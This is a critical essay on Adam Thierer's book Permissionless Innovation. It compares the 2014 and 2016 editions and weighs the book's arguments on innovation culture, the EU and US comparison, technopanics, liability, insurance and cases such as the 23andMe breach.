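# Adam Thierer's Permissionless Innovation: the arguments of the 2014 and 2016 editions

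## How the book explains innovation by culture, policy attitudes and adaptation

*Permissionless Innovation* is a short book by the American policy analyst Adam Thierer. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University where he then worked, published it in 2014 and reissued it in a revised and expanded edition in 2016. Thierer argues that governments should allow experiments with new technologies and business models by default, unless somebody makes a compelling case that they would cause serious harm. He would deal with most harms after they appear, and restrict a technology in advance only in the rare cases where a catastrophic and irreversible harm is clear and immediate. He contrasts this rule with the precautionary principle, which he defines as restricting an innovation until its developers prove it harmless.

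Thierer's case for letting people experiment without asking permission rests on a theory of where innovation comes from, which the second edition of *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016) sets out over four chapters. In this theory, a society's attitudes toward risk and failure shape what its officials allow, which determines how much people experiment. Experiments, including failed ones, produce growth. That growth ruins some businesses and upsets many habits, but people get used to the changes sooner than they expect. Their ability to adapt also supports the case for allowing experiments, since there is less reason to stop anyone from trying things if people will adjust anyway.

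Most of the economic half of this explanation is new in the 2016 edition. The first edition of *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014) covered fears about new technology, how people adapt to it and the early ban on commercial internet traffic, but it did not make a comparison with Europe or discuss firms taking their work abroad.

### Culture, creative destruction and growth

Thierer cites two economic historians to support his claim that attitudes come first. Deirdre McCloskey holds that a change in common opinion about markets and innovation caused the Industrial Revolution and, with it, modern growth. Joel Mokyr writes that technological progress needs "tolerance toward the unfamiliar and the eccentric," and compares it to a vulnerable plant that can stop growing after quite small changes in its surroundings. Thierer therefore advises officials to give entrepreneurs a green light,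 a clear sign that the government accepts risk-taking even when it hurts established firms.

The step from culture to policy is bigger than Thierer admits. McCloskey describes what a whole society thought of markets and invention. A country can admire its entrepreneurs and still license them heavily, and Thierer himself acknowledges that policymakers have limited influence over culture.

Thierer sorts people into two camps by their attitude to change, and takes the names from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which contrasts "dynamism" with "stasis." Dynamists see progress as decentralized trial and error, in which people learn from their mistakes and correct them. The stasis camp includes reactionaries, who want to hold on to the past, and technocrats, who want change to follow a plan. Both groups end up wanting someone to control change. In 2014 Thierer proposed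 calling everyone in the stasis camp a technocrat for simplicity. He dropped the proposal in 2016, which is an improvement, because someone who wants to keep the village shop and someone who wants to audit a credit-scoring algorithm will ask for different laws. The division is still crude, since many people want drugs tested before sale but don't care what anyone does with a website.

Thierer uses the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea of "creative destruction" to explain how experiment leads to growth. Schumpeter held that firms compete mainly by introducing new products and new ways of organizing, and that this competition displaces the leading ones. For example, News Corp bought the social network MySpace for $580 million in 2005, and soon afterward a *Guardian* writer asked whether it would ever lose its monopoly. News Corp sold it for $35 million in 2011. Thierer also argues that because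 somebody always loses this way, opposition to change will always be loud in the short term.

Thierer cites a 2010 paper from the US Department of Commerce that linked technological innovation to three-quarters of American economic growth since the Second World War. He also cites two economic surveys, from 2003 and 2006, that attributed 30 to 34 percent of growth in Western countries to technological progress. He presents these figures as agreeing, but the Commerce Department's is more than twice the surveys', which suggests that the economists were measuring different things. Another estimate he cites attributes 80 percent of the gap between rich and poor nations to differences in adopting technology, which is not the same as inventing it.

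None of this matters much to the basic point that innovation drives growth, which hardly any economist doubts. But none of these figures measures regulation, so the case for a light-touch policy also needs evidence that people innovate more where governments impose fewer restrictions in advance. The book relies on the histories of America and Europe for that evidence.

### The American story

Thierer's main example is the internet. ARPAnet, the US government network from which it grew, banned commercial traffic, and a 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending email over it for profit or politics was "both anti-social and illegal." The 2014 edition dates the end of the ban to 1989, and the 2016 edition to the early 1990s. Thierer grants that the people behind the rule probably meant well and could not imagine what an open network would bring. Nobody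 could see what the ban had prevented until it ended and online shops, search engines, blogs and social networks appeared. He regularly uses this example to illustrate opportunity cost, the benefit people give up when they choose one course over another. He takes the emphasis on unseen effects from Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economic writer.

The example is good but has a complication. Thierer lists email among the innovations that took off once the network opened, yet the handbook he quotes was already warning students about email in 1982. Engineers invented both email and the network under the ban, with public money. Opening the network changed how many people could use them and what anyone could sell there.

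The 2016 edition then recounts the politics, beginning with the Clinton administration's decision in the mid-1990s to allow open commercialization of the internet. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 did not extend the old telephone and broadcasting rules to the internet, and it contained Section 230, which shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. In 1997 the administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which Thierer treats almost as a founding document. The administration wanted the private sector to lead and the internet to develop as "a market driven arena not a regulated industry." Where government had to step in, it should aim for minimal, predictable and simple law. In 1998 the Internet Tax Freedom Act blocked discriminatory taxes on the internet at every level of government.

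Thierer describes early American internet policy as a deliberate, bipartisan decision to allow innovation. That is largely accurate, but part of the American default came from the First Amendment. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, and the Supreme Court struck down that rule on First Amendment grounds the following year. Another country could adopt the 1997 Framework word for word and still lack that constitutional protection.

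### Europe, and what else is different there

One country in one decade cannot show what caused what, and in 2016 Thierer supplies a comparison. Beginning with the Data Protection Directive of 1995, the European Union set rules for collecting and using personal data that he regards as highly restrictive and precautionary through and through. He pairs the law with a culture in which business failure carries a stigma, and contrasts it with the Silicon Valley motto "fail fast, fail often." Then he gives the results:

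- A Booz & Company list of the ten most innovative companies contained nine American firms and Samsung.
- The 15 most valuable internet companies were together worth nearly $2.5 trillion. Eleven were American and none were European.
- In 2015 Apple, Google and Facebook were each worth more than all of Europe's billion-dollar technology start-ups combined.

The gap is real and enormous. Whether data rules made it is another matter, and the lists themselves give grounds for doubt. The nine American firms include Tesla, 3M, General Electric and Procter & Gamble, which make cars, industrial goods and household products, so rules on online advertising are an odd explanation for their rank. Seven of the nine are older than the Directive; only Google and Tesla came after it. The list of 15 also leaves room for four companies that are neither American nor European. By 2015 Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu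 were among the largest internet firms anywhere, and they had grown up under a government that licenses and censors the internet. (A defender could reply that Chinese officials were fairly relaxed about payments and personal data in those years. That would be a point about particular rules, though, and no longer one about a national attitude.)

Thierer blames both the stigma of failure and regulation, but the two occur together, so his comparison cannot show how much each contributes. If the stigma accounts for most of the difference, repealing the data rules will not make Munich as innovative as Silicon Valley.

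Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, makes the fullest case for other causes in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She argues that the American lead rests on deeper features of the country's legal and technological system, which Europe has so far failed to reproduce. European start-ups face shallower capital markets, harsher bankruptcy laws, and a market still split by language and national law. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend new work, began with the joke that regulation is the one technology sector Europe leads. Bradford accepts that Europe leads in regulation but denies that this explains its lag in technology.

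Bradford and Thierer agree most closely about bankruptcy. A founder who would owe debts for years after failing has good reason to be careful, whatever his neighbors think of failure, and it is hard for an outsider to tell whether stigma or bankruptcy law is making him cautious. But their remedies differ a lot. In Bradford's account, a government can keep its privacy rules and work on insolvency law and capital markets instead.

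The best evidence for Thierer, and the closest anyone has come to measuring Bastiat's unseen losses, is a study published after he wrote. It examines the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, which requires app developers to ask users' permission before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the regulation drove out about a third of the available apps, and that half as many new apps appeared in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of how users choose apps and developers decide to enter the market, they also estimated that the regulation lowers both total app use and consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay) by about a third in the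 long run.

The apps did become less intrusive, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the study. But in a 2022 response, University of Oxford researchers raised a serious objection to the numbers. They pointed out that the study had no control group of comparable apps unaffected by the regulation, and that it lacked a key variable. They thought other changes in the Play Store might explain the exits better and that the estimate was probably too high. The missing control group also weakens the figure for new apps, since anything else that changed in the store in 2018 could also have affected it.

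Even if the estimate is too high, a result this large supports the claim that privacy rules substantially reduce experimentation. It is much weaker evidence for why Europe lags the United States, because the GDPR binds any developer with European users, including Americans, and took effect years after the gap had opened. Strict data rules have probably deprived Europe of a good many new products, but they probably explain only a minor part of why it has no company like Google.

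The argument has since moved to artificial intelligence without changing much. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) contrasts Bradford's article with the position of the Trump administration, whose vice president, JD Vance, told an international summit that Europe was "late to the race" because of its digital rules. Thierer's chapter makes the same argument, and Bradford's answer to it is the same as before. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening parts of its data and AI rules. If the proposal is adopted, Europe will have lighter rules with the same culture and capital markets, which may provide a better test of the argument than the comparisons available so far.

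### Free World Dialup and the drones

In both editions, Thierer illustrates the effect of regulatory delay with Free World Dialup, an American start-up of the early 2000s that let people talk over the internet for free. He quotes the account of Jonathan Askin, the company's legal counsel and a former attorney at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator. The company's American lawyers had it ask the FCC to confirm that telephone regulation did not apply. Askin says the FCC took 18 months to agree, which he calls "lightning regulatory speed." By his account, Skype's foreign founders went ahead without asking and gained a two-year head start, and Free World Dialup eventually shut down. Thierer draws the lesson from the consultant Larry Downes, whose "law of disruption" holds that technology changes exponentially while legal systems change incrementally.

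Askin's dates are slightly unfair to the FCC. The company filed its petition in February 2003, Skype appeared that August, and the FCC ruled in February 2004. The FCC did not forbid the service, which was already running when the company filed. The company was hurt by not knowing whether the rules applied, and by lawyers who took the question seriously. This arguably helps Thierer's case, because it means that even a regulator who says yes can do damage. The example does not support his chapter on Europe, since Skype's founders were a Swede and a Dane and its programmers worked in Estonia.

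Thierer uses the term "global innovation arbitrage" for innovators moving to the countries whose rules suit them best. Drones are the clearest example. Congress had told the Federal Aviation Administration to produce a plan for fitting drones into American airspace by September 2015, and the agency missed the deadline. Amazon warned the agency by letter that it would "divert even more" of its drone research abroad if it didn't get permission to test outdoors soon. Britain and Australia were more welcoming, and Amazon's first drone delivery to a customer took place in Cambridgeshire, England, in December 2016.

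So firms do respond to rules, at least when deciding where to run tests. But Britain, which Thierer praises for its openness to driverless cars, genetic testing and home-sharing as well as drones, was a member of the European Union in 2016 and was subject to the same Data Protection Directive as Germany. The United States is the laggard in these examples. A country can be relaxed about aircraft and strict about data, which the idea of a national disposition toward risk does not capture very well.

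### Fear, and getting used to things

The last step in Thierer's argument is that people will adapt to the disruption. He begins by explaining why they expect otherwise. People give bad news more weight than good, and judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, so plane crashes frighten them more than ladders do. Parents forget that their own parents complained about the gadgets they grew up with. Alarm also sells newspapers, raises money for advocacy groups, and helps established companies that face a new rival. When enough of these factors combine, they produce a technopanic, an intense public and political reaction against a new technology or medium, especially one that young people use.

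The psychological explanation for these fears is mostly convincing, but it doesn't show which fears are wrong, because the same biases would produce the same alarm about a harmless gadget and a deadly one. Interests also lead people both to stoke fears and to dismiss them. For example, a company that sells a new technology has an incentive to call its critics hysterical.

Thierer describes a familiar cycle in which people fear and resist a new technology, gradually adapt to it, and then assimilate it. His best example is the camera. When cheap photography spread in the late 1800s, the *New York Times* protested against "Kodak fiends" who took pictures of strangers. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published "The Right to Privacy" in the *Harvard Law Review*, complaining that instantaneous photographs had invaded "the sacred precincts of private and domestic life." People still came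 to like cameras and developed manners for using them. Critics lost the argument about cameras in public, but they won much of the argument about misuse. American courts built the modern right to sue over invasions of privacy largely on Warren and Brandeis's essay, and New York passed a statute in 1903 against using a person's picture in advertising without consent.

Gmail is harder to judge. When Google launched it in 2004, it offered free email with generous storage, funded by ads matched to keywords in each message. Privacy advocates objected that Google would be reading people's mail and pressed for restrictions. Gmail still had 425 million users by the summer of 2012, and Thierer concludes that they adjusted their expectations of privacy in return for clear benefits. That figure shows that people accepted the trade, but not whether it was a good one or how it affected people who wrote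 to Gmail users from other providers. In 2017 Google said it would stop scanning consumer Gmail to target ads, and the service continued.

In 2014 Thierer wrote that such cases "prove" society usually finds ways to adapt. In 2016 he rightly changed the word to "illustrate." He had picked eight technologies that people once feared and now use, from the telegraph to location services on phones, so the list was bound to show adaptation. All eight are also information technologies, where the typical harm is to privacy or manners and getting used to the technology may be most of the remedy.

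Fears can also fade because somebody acted on them. One of the eight is the transistor, which raised the prospect of tiny microphones everywhere. In 1966, *Life* magazine ran a cover story on snooping devices sold over the counter. Thierer observes that the predicted wave of bugging never came. He does not mention that in 1968 Congress made it a federal crime to manufacture or sell devices designed mainly for secret eavesdropping.

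His own explanation relies on social norms, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines as shared attitudes about what people ought and ought not to do. Film audiences shush people who talk on their phones. Diners stack their phones in the middle of the table, and whoever reaches for one first pays the bill. Advocacy groups, journalists and angry customers on social media put similar pressure on companies. In each of these cases, somebody can see the offense. People in a locker room can see someone taking pictures, but they may never hear of a firm that resells their location data, and norms can only influence that firm after somebody finds out what it does.

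Thierer concedes in the 2016 edition that muddling through is not always "neat or pretty," and that the next disruption could be worse than the last. He replies that people learn a great deal by living through change, and that blocking it also has drawbacks. This argument is persuasive about the use of phones at dinner, but much less so about physical hazards, which his eight cases leave out.

Leaded gasoline would have looked like a textbook technopanic for decades. It went on sale in 1923. After refinery workers died of lead poisoning the next year, several American cities banned it and its makers suspended sales. A government committee then found no good grounds for a ban, sales resumed, and the public stopped worrying. But the worries were justified, because lead from exhaust damaged children's brains for two generations. The United States finished removing it from road fuel only in 1996.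 Asbestos prevents people from learning in time in a different way, since the cancers it causes usually appear decades after exposure, when builders have already used it widely. Neither danger would clearly have been immediate enough to meet Thierer's test for restricting a technology in advance.

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Pregnant women took it for nausea, and about 10,000 children were born with severe defects before the company withdrew it in late 1961. Americans mostly escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept refusing to approve it without better safety data. In his opening chapter, Thierer complains at some length that the same agency's reviews are slow, costly and unpredictable. The complaint may well be fair, but he does not mention there that Congress tightened those reviews in 1962 because of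 thalidomide.

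## What the book would do about harm: education, lawsuits, insurance and targeted rules

People do not get used to every harm, so Thierer also needs something to offer those whom a new technology injures. His policy chapter (chapter VI in 2016, section V in 2014) begins with a scale of four responses to risk:

- Prohibition: banning a product or suppressing information.
- Anticipatory regulation: licenses, permits, restrictive defaults and other rules that apply before anything goes wrong.
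- Resiliency: education, labeling, tools for users and industry self-regulation.
- Adaptation: learning to live with a risk through experience, experiment and social norms.

Thierer associates prohibition and anticipatory regulation with the precautionary principle, and prefers to start with the least restrictive responses. He argues that officials should try patience and education before they legislate, and reserve preemptive rules for the rare harms that are clear, catastrophic, immediate and irreversible. Any remedy should be narrow enough to avoid restricting a technology's good uses.

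Oddly, the scale omits lawsuits, contracts and enforcement by consumer protection agencies, although Thierer relies on all three once somebody has been hurt. Education can prevent injuries but can't compensate the people who suffer them.

### Education and design

Thierer calls his favored approach "educate and empower." Schools would teach digital literacy, including how to judge what students find online and how to behave there. As a model, he offers a program that Fordham University's law school launched in 2013 to teach middle school students about strong passwords, online reputations and targeted advertising. Adults would get browser tools that limit tracking, along with public campaigns like those that promote forest fire prevention and seat belt use.

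The seat belt is an awkward example. After years of publicity, only about 14 percent of Americans wore one in 1984, when New York became the first state to require it. By 1987, many other states had followed and the figure was about 42 percent. Cars had belts because federal rules had required them since 1968. Publicity alone hadn't achieved much, though it probably made the laws easier to accept.

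Under "privacy by design," a company builds privacy protection into its product from the start. It tells customers what it collects, secures the data and asks before passing anything on. Thierer wants companies to do this voluntarily, and to design for safety and security in the same way. He is encouraged by the growth of the privacy profession, whose international association went from a few hundred members in 2000 to almost 14,000 in 2013. He expects these specialists to fix problems as they appear, since designers can't foresee them all.

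Thierer takes his account of corporate privacy officers' work from interviews by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan. But those officers gave much of the credit for their influence to state data breach laws and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. Such voluntary efforts may therefore depend on having a regulator.

### Lawsuits, contracts and the FTC

Where law is necessary, Thierer wants "simple rules for a complex world," a phrase he takes from the legal scholar Richard Epstein. He mostly means existing general laws, applied after harm occurs. The first is tort law, under which injured people can sue for compensation. A firm doesn't need permission to sell a risky product, but it must pay for the damage if a court finds it liable, which gives it a reason to make the product safer.

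The 2014 entry on torts is brief. In 2016 Thierer lists the main kinds of claim. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the firm failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the firm pays even if it was careful. A design-defect claim is about a flaw in the product's design rather than one badly made unit, and a failure-to-warn claim is about a danger the maker should have disclosed to buyers. People can also sue for a privacy violation called "intrusion upon seclusion," an offensive invasion of someone's private affairs.

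Property law covers trespass, and many states have "Peeping Tom" laws against spying into homes. Contract law holds companies to their promises, but it is weaker than it looks because the company usually writes the contract. Since a 2011 Supreme Court decision, firms have had wide freedom to include clauses that require customers to go to private arbitration individually and rule out class actions, in which many people sue together. Thierer expects class actions to enforce companies' promises, but his chapter doesn't discuss these clauses.

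The FTC can act even if no customer sues. It enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," so a company that breaks its own privacy policy risks a deception case. To count as unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Speculative harm doesn't count, and emotional harm ordinarily doesn't either. (Thierer dated this test to 1980 in the first edition and to 1984 in the second. The first edition was right: 1984 is the year of the case to which the FTC attached its statement.)

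Thierer understandably likes the test, because it requires a real injury and a weighing of benefits against harms. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offense under this law, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering consumers' money through the courts. In data security cases, the FTC typically gets a settlement that requires 20 years of outside assessments, which regulates the company before any further breach.

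If officials still want a new rule, Thierer would rather they require disclosure than restrict products. He cites film and video game ratings, which parents can take in at a glance, and website privacy policies, which hardly anyone reads. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated in 2008 that an American would need around 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every site they visited. Disclosure is more useful after something has gone wrong. State laws, starting with California's in 2003, require companies to tell people when their data has been breached, and many victims learn only from these notices that they have someone to sue.

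### Limits on new rules

Thierer would have each new technology law or regulation expire 18 months to two years after enactment unless policymakers renewed it. He bases the timetable on Moore's Law, the observation that computing power doubles about every 18 months. Policymakers would also review all existing technology laws and regulations and repeal those they couldn't justify.

Two years is too short for most rules. An agency as slow as the FCC was with Free World Dialup would have to start renewing a rule within months of its taking effect. The proposal also has no exception for technology laws that Thierer likes, such as Section 230, so platforms would have to ask Congress to renew their immunity every two years. Longer periods can work. Congress first passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act for three years, renewed it several times and made it permanent in 2016.

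The second edition has a new section on "deregulating down." When Uber competes with taxis, taxi owners complain that only they have to pay for licenses and obey price controls. Thierer agrees that this is unfair, but he would relax the taxi rules instead of extending them to Uber. That is a good answer for a cap on the number of taxis, which mainly protects people who already own one, but relaxing vehicle inspections would leave passengers in both kinds of car less protected than extending inspections to Uber would.

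Thierer would require any remaining rule to pass a benefit-cost analysis. Under the White House procedure he describes, an agency explains the problem, sets out the alternatives (including lawsuits, state action and no rule at all) and estimates the benefits and costs of each, in numbers where it can. He complains that agencies often do this badly and that the FTC and FCC didn't have to do it at all. He would extend the requirement to them, and have agencies check after adoption whether each rule had been worth it. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies such as these to submit significant rules for White House review, which is much of what Thierer asked for.

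Nobody can count the products that a rule will prevent or the accidents that an untested product will cause. Thierer puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the rule, so when the numbers are mostly guesses, the rule will often be rejected.

### A drone in the neighborhood

Suppose a hobbyist's drone hovers outside a bedroom window and then falls on a parked car. In his case study on private drones, Thierer suggests that Peeping Tom laws, nuisance, property rights and privacy torts may cover the worst spying. The operator would pay damages for the car, just as a driver would. Courts would work out the standards case by case, and companies could meanwhile agree on good practice, as a 2015 White House memorandum encouraged them to do. Thierer concedes that some drone regulation is "likely inevitable."

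This is reasonable if somebody can find the operator. In December 2018, reported drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day and disrupted the travel of about 140,000 people. Police never identified a culprit or established for certain that there was a drone, so the airlines had nobody to sue. American drone owners have to register with the government, and most drones must now broadcast an identifying signal. These rules apply before any harm occurs, and without them victims may not know whom to sue.

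The comparison with drivers also works against Thierer's argument. Drivers pay for the damage they cause, but they also need a license, a registered car and, in almost every state, liability insurance before they can legally drive.

### When the firm cannot pay

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when lawsuits are enough. He compared them with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay in full, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. Thierer makes a strong case on knowledge and running costs, since firms usually know their own products better than officials do and courts only have to deal with accidents that happen. He says much less about firms that can't pay or that nobody sues.

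Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed injurers who cannot pay everything they owe. For example, a product might have a 2 percent chance of causing $100 million in harm, and a round of testing might cut that chance to 1 percent. Expected harm would fall from $2 million to $1 million, so the testing is worth up to $1 million to society. But if the firm has only $10 million in assets, that is the most a court can take. The firm's own expected loss falls only from $200,000 to $100,000, so it will spend at most $100,000 on testing. If the testing costs $500,000, the firm won't do it, even though the benefit to society exceeds the cost.

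In general, cutting the chance of harm by Δp is worth Δp × H to society, where H is the size of the harm. To the firm it is worth Δp × q × min(A, H), where A is the firm's assets and q is the chance that victims sue and win. If q is one half, the testing is worth only $50,000 to the firm.

Thierer adds that firms also fear bad press and lost customers. This is true, but the fear mostly restrains firms that expect to be around for a long time. Google can pay for almost any accident it is likely to cause. Lawsuits have the least effect on small newcomers, which may be unable to pay damages and are the firms Thierer most wants to protect from regulators.

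*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984) found that regulation, like liability, misses the right level of safety, because regulators lack information, and that using the two together is generally best. Shavell thought existing practice was broadly sensible, with courts mainly handling ordinary accidents and direct rules covering serious hazards to health or the environment.

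### Insurance

Insurance might close the gap between what a firm owes and what it can pay, but neither edition includes it among the remedies in the policy chapter. Thierer and Michael Wilt make the case for it in a ten-point checklist, which condenses Thierer's companion paper *Permissionless Innovation and Public Policy: A 10-Point Blueprint*. They advise officials to wait for insurance markets to develop, and expect insurance policies to emerge for driverless cars, drones and 3-D printers. They think some robots are unlikely to reach a mass market until insurers cover the riskiest scenarios.

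Suppose the firm in the example has $100 million of coverage. A premium equal to the expected payout would be $2 million without the testing and $1 million with it. If the insurer can check whether the firm tests, the firm will spend $500,000 on testing to save $1 million. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and the firm loses even the small incentive it had before. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, reached this result for compulsory insurance, which tends to improve care when insurers can observe that care and weaken it when they can't.

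The firm probably won't buy that much coverage voluntarily, though, because it expects to lose only $200,000 without insurance, and the premium is at least $1 million. Waiting for a market does not solve this. A law requiring insurance might, but it would be a kind of permission requirement, and Shavell warns that it can shut out firms with few assets whose activities are worthwhile.

Insurers may also be slow to offer coverage. Molk's *Barriers to Insurance Innovation* explains that new risks are hard to price and very small relative to the portfolios of reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers). Because reinsurance contracts run for a year, reinsurers have little reason to develop a line of business that might grow later. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and that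 insurers still could not verify customers' precautions.

Specialists disagree about how much insurers can do for safety. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI risks in ways that make firms more careful. Cristian Trout replied on the website of LawAI, a legal research institute, that insurers could do a lot to reduce harm, but that many conditions would have to be met. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists firms' inability to pay among the distortions that affect whether insurance improves safety.

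Ride-hailing provides some evidence for both sides, because the market responded quickly to a gap in insurance, but only after a death and under scrutiny from legislators. On New Year's Eve 2013 an Uber driver hit and killed a six-year-old girl in San Francisco. Uber denied responsibility because he was between passengers, and ordinary car policies often exclude commercial driving. Within three months Uber had added coverage for the time between rides, and California required it from July 2015.

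### The 23andMe breach

In both editions Thierer presents 23andMe, which sells genetic tests by mail, as a firm that the Food and Drug Administration held back. In 2013 the agency ordered it to stop marketing health information with its tests. The company's worst accident was a different kind of problem, a data breach in 2023. Attackers used passwords stolen from other websites to get into about 14,000 accounts. They then used a feature that connects customers with their genetic relatives to collect data on about 6.9 million people.

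Education might have helped the 14,000, who had reused their passwords, but nearly all of the other victims could have protected themselves only by staying out of the feature. Better design would have helped more, but the company did not require a second login step from everyone until after the breach. It also rewrote its terms of service that November, which made it harder for customers to bring arbitration claims in large groups.

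Customers sued 23andMe within days. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay $30 million, less than $5 for each person affected before lawyers' fees, and said it expected insurance to cover about $25 million of the settlement and related legal costs. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, mainly because it had never made an annual profit and few people need a second genetic test. The victims then had to seek payment alongside its other creditors. A nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki later bought most of the business for $305 million, and the settlement fund grew to as much as $50 million.

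The lawsuits produced some compensation, but they were less effective as a deterrent, because the company expected an insurer to pay most of the bill and that insurer had evidently not made the company require the second login step.

The Supreme Court also made privacy suits harder to bring in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The court let 1,853 of them seek damages for the error because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses. It held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm and so lacked standing, the right to bring the claim in federal court.

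Lower courts have since disagreed about data breaches, but victims generally do better if a criminal has misused their data or offered it for sale, as happened with 23andMe, than if they only fear future misuse. In both editions Thierer quotes a 2012 article claiming that courts were "dramatically" broadening their view of damages from breaches. He gives a better guide in a note to the same chapter, where he quotes Peter Fleischer, a privacy lawyer at Google, who wrote that most privacy class actions soon end in dismissal or a nuisance settlement because the plaintiffs can't show harm.

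### Platforms and class actions

Thierer trusts lawsuits to deal with harm, but he opposes holding online platforms liable for what their users do. In 2016 he added a defense of Section 230, arguing that the user who causes the harm should be liable. If platforms were liable instead, he argues, they would have less reason to stay open to everyone, and sites such as eBay, Wikipedia and YouTube might not have survived. In the checklist, Thierer and Wilt suggest that makers of 3-D printers and certain robots may also need limited immunity for what other people do with their machines.

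But the user is often anonymous or poor. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and asked the company to remove the posts, but more appeared. He never found out who was responsible, and in 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred his suit against America Online.

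There is still a good case for immunity. A platform earns almost nothing from a single post, so if it could be held liable for one, it would delete anything doubtful, including much that is true. Making it liable only after a complaint would help people like Zeran, but it would also encourage complaints from anyone who wanted a post removed. Thierer may well have chosen the better rule, but he should have included Zeran's loss among its drawbacks, especially since he asks regulators in the same chapter to consider the drawbacks of their own rules.

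Thierer is less consistent about class actions. In chapter VI he says they discipline companies that mishandle data. In his case study on driverless cars, he warns that "the threat of class action lawsuits looms large" and could slow adoption. A few lines later he says the tort system exists to handle such problems. In chapter V he also agrees with his colleague Eli Dourado that going to court is slow and expensive, and that fear of liability discourages internet providers from sharing information about attacks.

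Thierer could remove some of the conflict by distinguishing actual injuries from hypothetical ones, but he doesn't. In 2015 drivers sued Toyota, Ford and General Motors because hackers might someday take control of their cars. The drivers did not claim that anyone had hacked them, and a judge dismissed the case that November. With the distinction, Thierer could consistently object to suits like this one and welcome suits over real breaches. It would not resolve Dourado's complaints about cost and delay, which apply just as much when the injury is real.

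## How the book was received and used in technology policy

Thierer wrote for policymakers, and less than a year after the first edition he summarized it for the Senate. In February 2015 the Commerce Committee held a hearing on the Internet of Things, everyday objects that contain sensors and connect to networks. In *The Connected World*, Thierer (2015) asked senators to signal clearly to entrepreneurs that innovation is allowed. He recommended the same remedies for privacy and security as in the book.

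Thierer attached forecasts that people would own between 25 billion and 212 billion of these devices by 2020. The actual number was probably around 12 billion. He warned the committee against basing policy on hypothetical worst cases, but the benefits he promised were also hypothetical.

Six weeks later the Senate unanimously passed a nonbinding resolution calling for a national strategy that would leave room for innovation and rely on agreed best practices. This matches Thierer's advice, but technology companies were asking for much the same thing.

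Congress set no security standards for consumer devices. In October 2016 attackers took over a large number of home cameras, video recorders and routers, many still set to their factory passwords, and used them to knock Twitter, Netflix and other sites offline for much of a day. Most of the owners probably never noticed. Education and adaptation work badly against this kind of attack because the owners, who could have changed the passwords, weren't the ones who suffered.

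### Friends of the book

Most of the praise came from people who already agreed with Thierer. L. Gordon Crovitz wrote a *Wall Street Journal* column about the book in May 2014. Thierer thanked him in *Crovitz on the End of the Permissionless Web* (2014), a post on Technology Liberation Front, a blog Thierer writes for, and called him one of the idea's most tireless defenders. In September 2015 Thierer was a guest on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm had invested in Airbnb, Lyft and a drone company, so it had a large financial stake in the debate.

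Veronique de Rugy, a colleague at Mercatus, extended the idea in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*. She kept Thierer's exception for the most serious harms but wanted the same default for work and consumption, so that people could, for example, braid hair without a license. She also criticized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for giving one company exclusive rights to colchicine, an old gout drug, as a reward for testing it. The price rose from 25 cents to $5 a pill. She does not mention that the company's trial found that a much lower dose worked about as well, with fewer side effects.

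In *Bureaucrats Stifle Innovation*, a column for the same magazine, Stossel (2016) built his argument around quotations from Thierer but left out his exceptions. Stossel trusted lawsuits to deal with mistakes, though he called the lawyers who bring them "parasitic."

Reviewers with no tie to Thierer's employer wrote only briefly about the book. getAbstract, which sells book summaries, called his case compelling. Econlib's *Recent Reading* (2014), a short note on a free-market economics site, recommended the book for making people question whether innovators need the government's permission. A reader named Tom West replied that no politician wants to tell an injured person that the injury had to be accepted for the sake of somebody else's future invention, a point Thierer never quite answers.

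There is little evidence that the book changed officials' minds. Thierer's own list of related essays at the Technology Liberation Front includes pieces about Senator Cory Booker, Maureen Ohlhausen of the FTC and J. Christopher Giancarlo of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. In March 2016, Giancarlo urged regulators to "do no harm" to blockchain, the shared ledger technology behind Bitcoin. But he cited 1990s internet policy as his model, which he could have drawn on without reading Thierer.

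### Whose permission?

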